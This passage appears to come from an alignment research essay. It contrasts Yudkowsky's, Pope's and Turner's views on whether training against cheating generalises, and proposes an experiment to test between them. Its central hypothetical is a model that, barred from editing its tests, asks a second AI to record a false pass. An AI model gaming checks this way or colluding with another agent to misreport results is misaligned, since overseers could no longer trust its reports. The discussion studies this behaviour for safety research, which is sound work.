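The view may also suit older models better than newer ones. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that models already seemed less shallow than a year before. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists reasons people give for expecting goal-directed AI systems, including that they would be valuable and that training may produce them unintentionally. A model that works for hours on one task has to search for another way when its first attempt fails, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on this kind of search.

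### When a new option appears

Suppose developers have trained a model not to edit the tests that check its code. Later it works alongside a second AI that records which tests have passed, and the model could ask that AI to record a pass.

Yudkowsky's argument predicts that the model will tend to do this if the option achieves what editing the tests used to achieve. It also predicts that corrections will fail more often as models become more capable, because the models will think of more options.

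Pope expects training to carry over to similar actions in similar circumstances, and expects current correction methods mostly to keep working as models become more capable. If the training covered many forms of cheating, the model should recognise the request as another form of cheating and not make it. Turner's *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* adds that a model needn't respond well in every situation. Turner describes a kind man who becomes abusive in one holiday home and, because he knows this about himself, can stay away from it. A model that knew it was prone to cheating might likewise ask someone else to keep the records.

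If the model has only a collection of responses, its behaviour in a new situation should depend on which familiar situation the new one most resembles. For example, it might ask for a false pass because its training included many polite requests to other agents, whether or not a false pass would help it.

Researchers could test these predictions against each other by running two versions of the task. In the first, a false pass would raise the model's score. In the second, the model would know that its score came from somewhere else. A model that still had its old goal should ask for a false pass much more often in the first version. A model that followed familiar patterns should ask about equally often in both, and one that had learned a general aversion to cheating should rarely ask in either.
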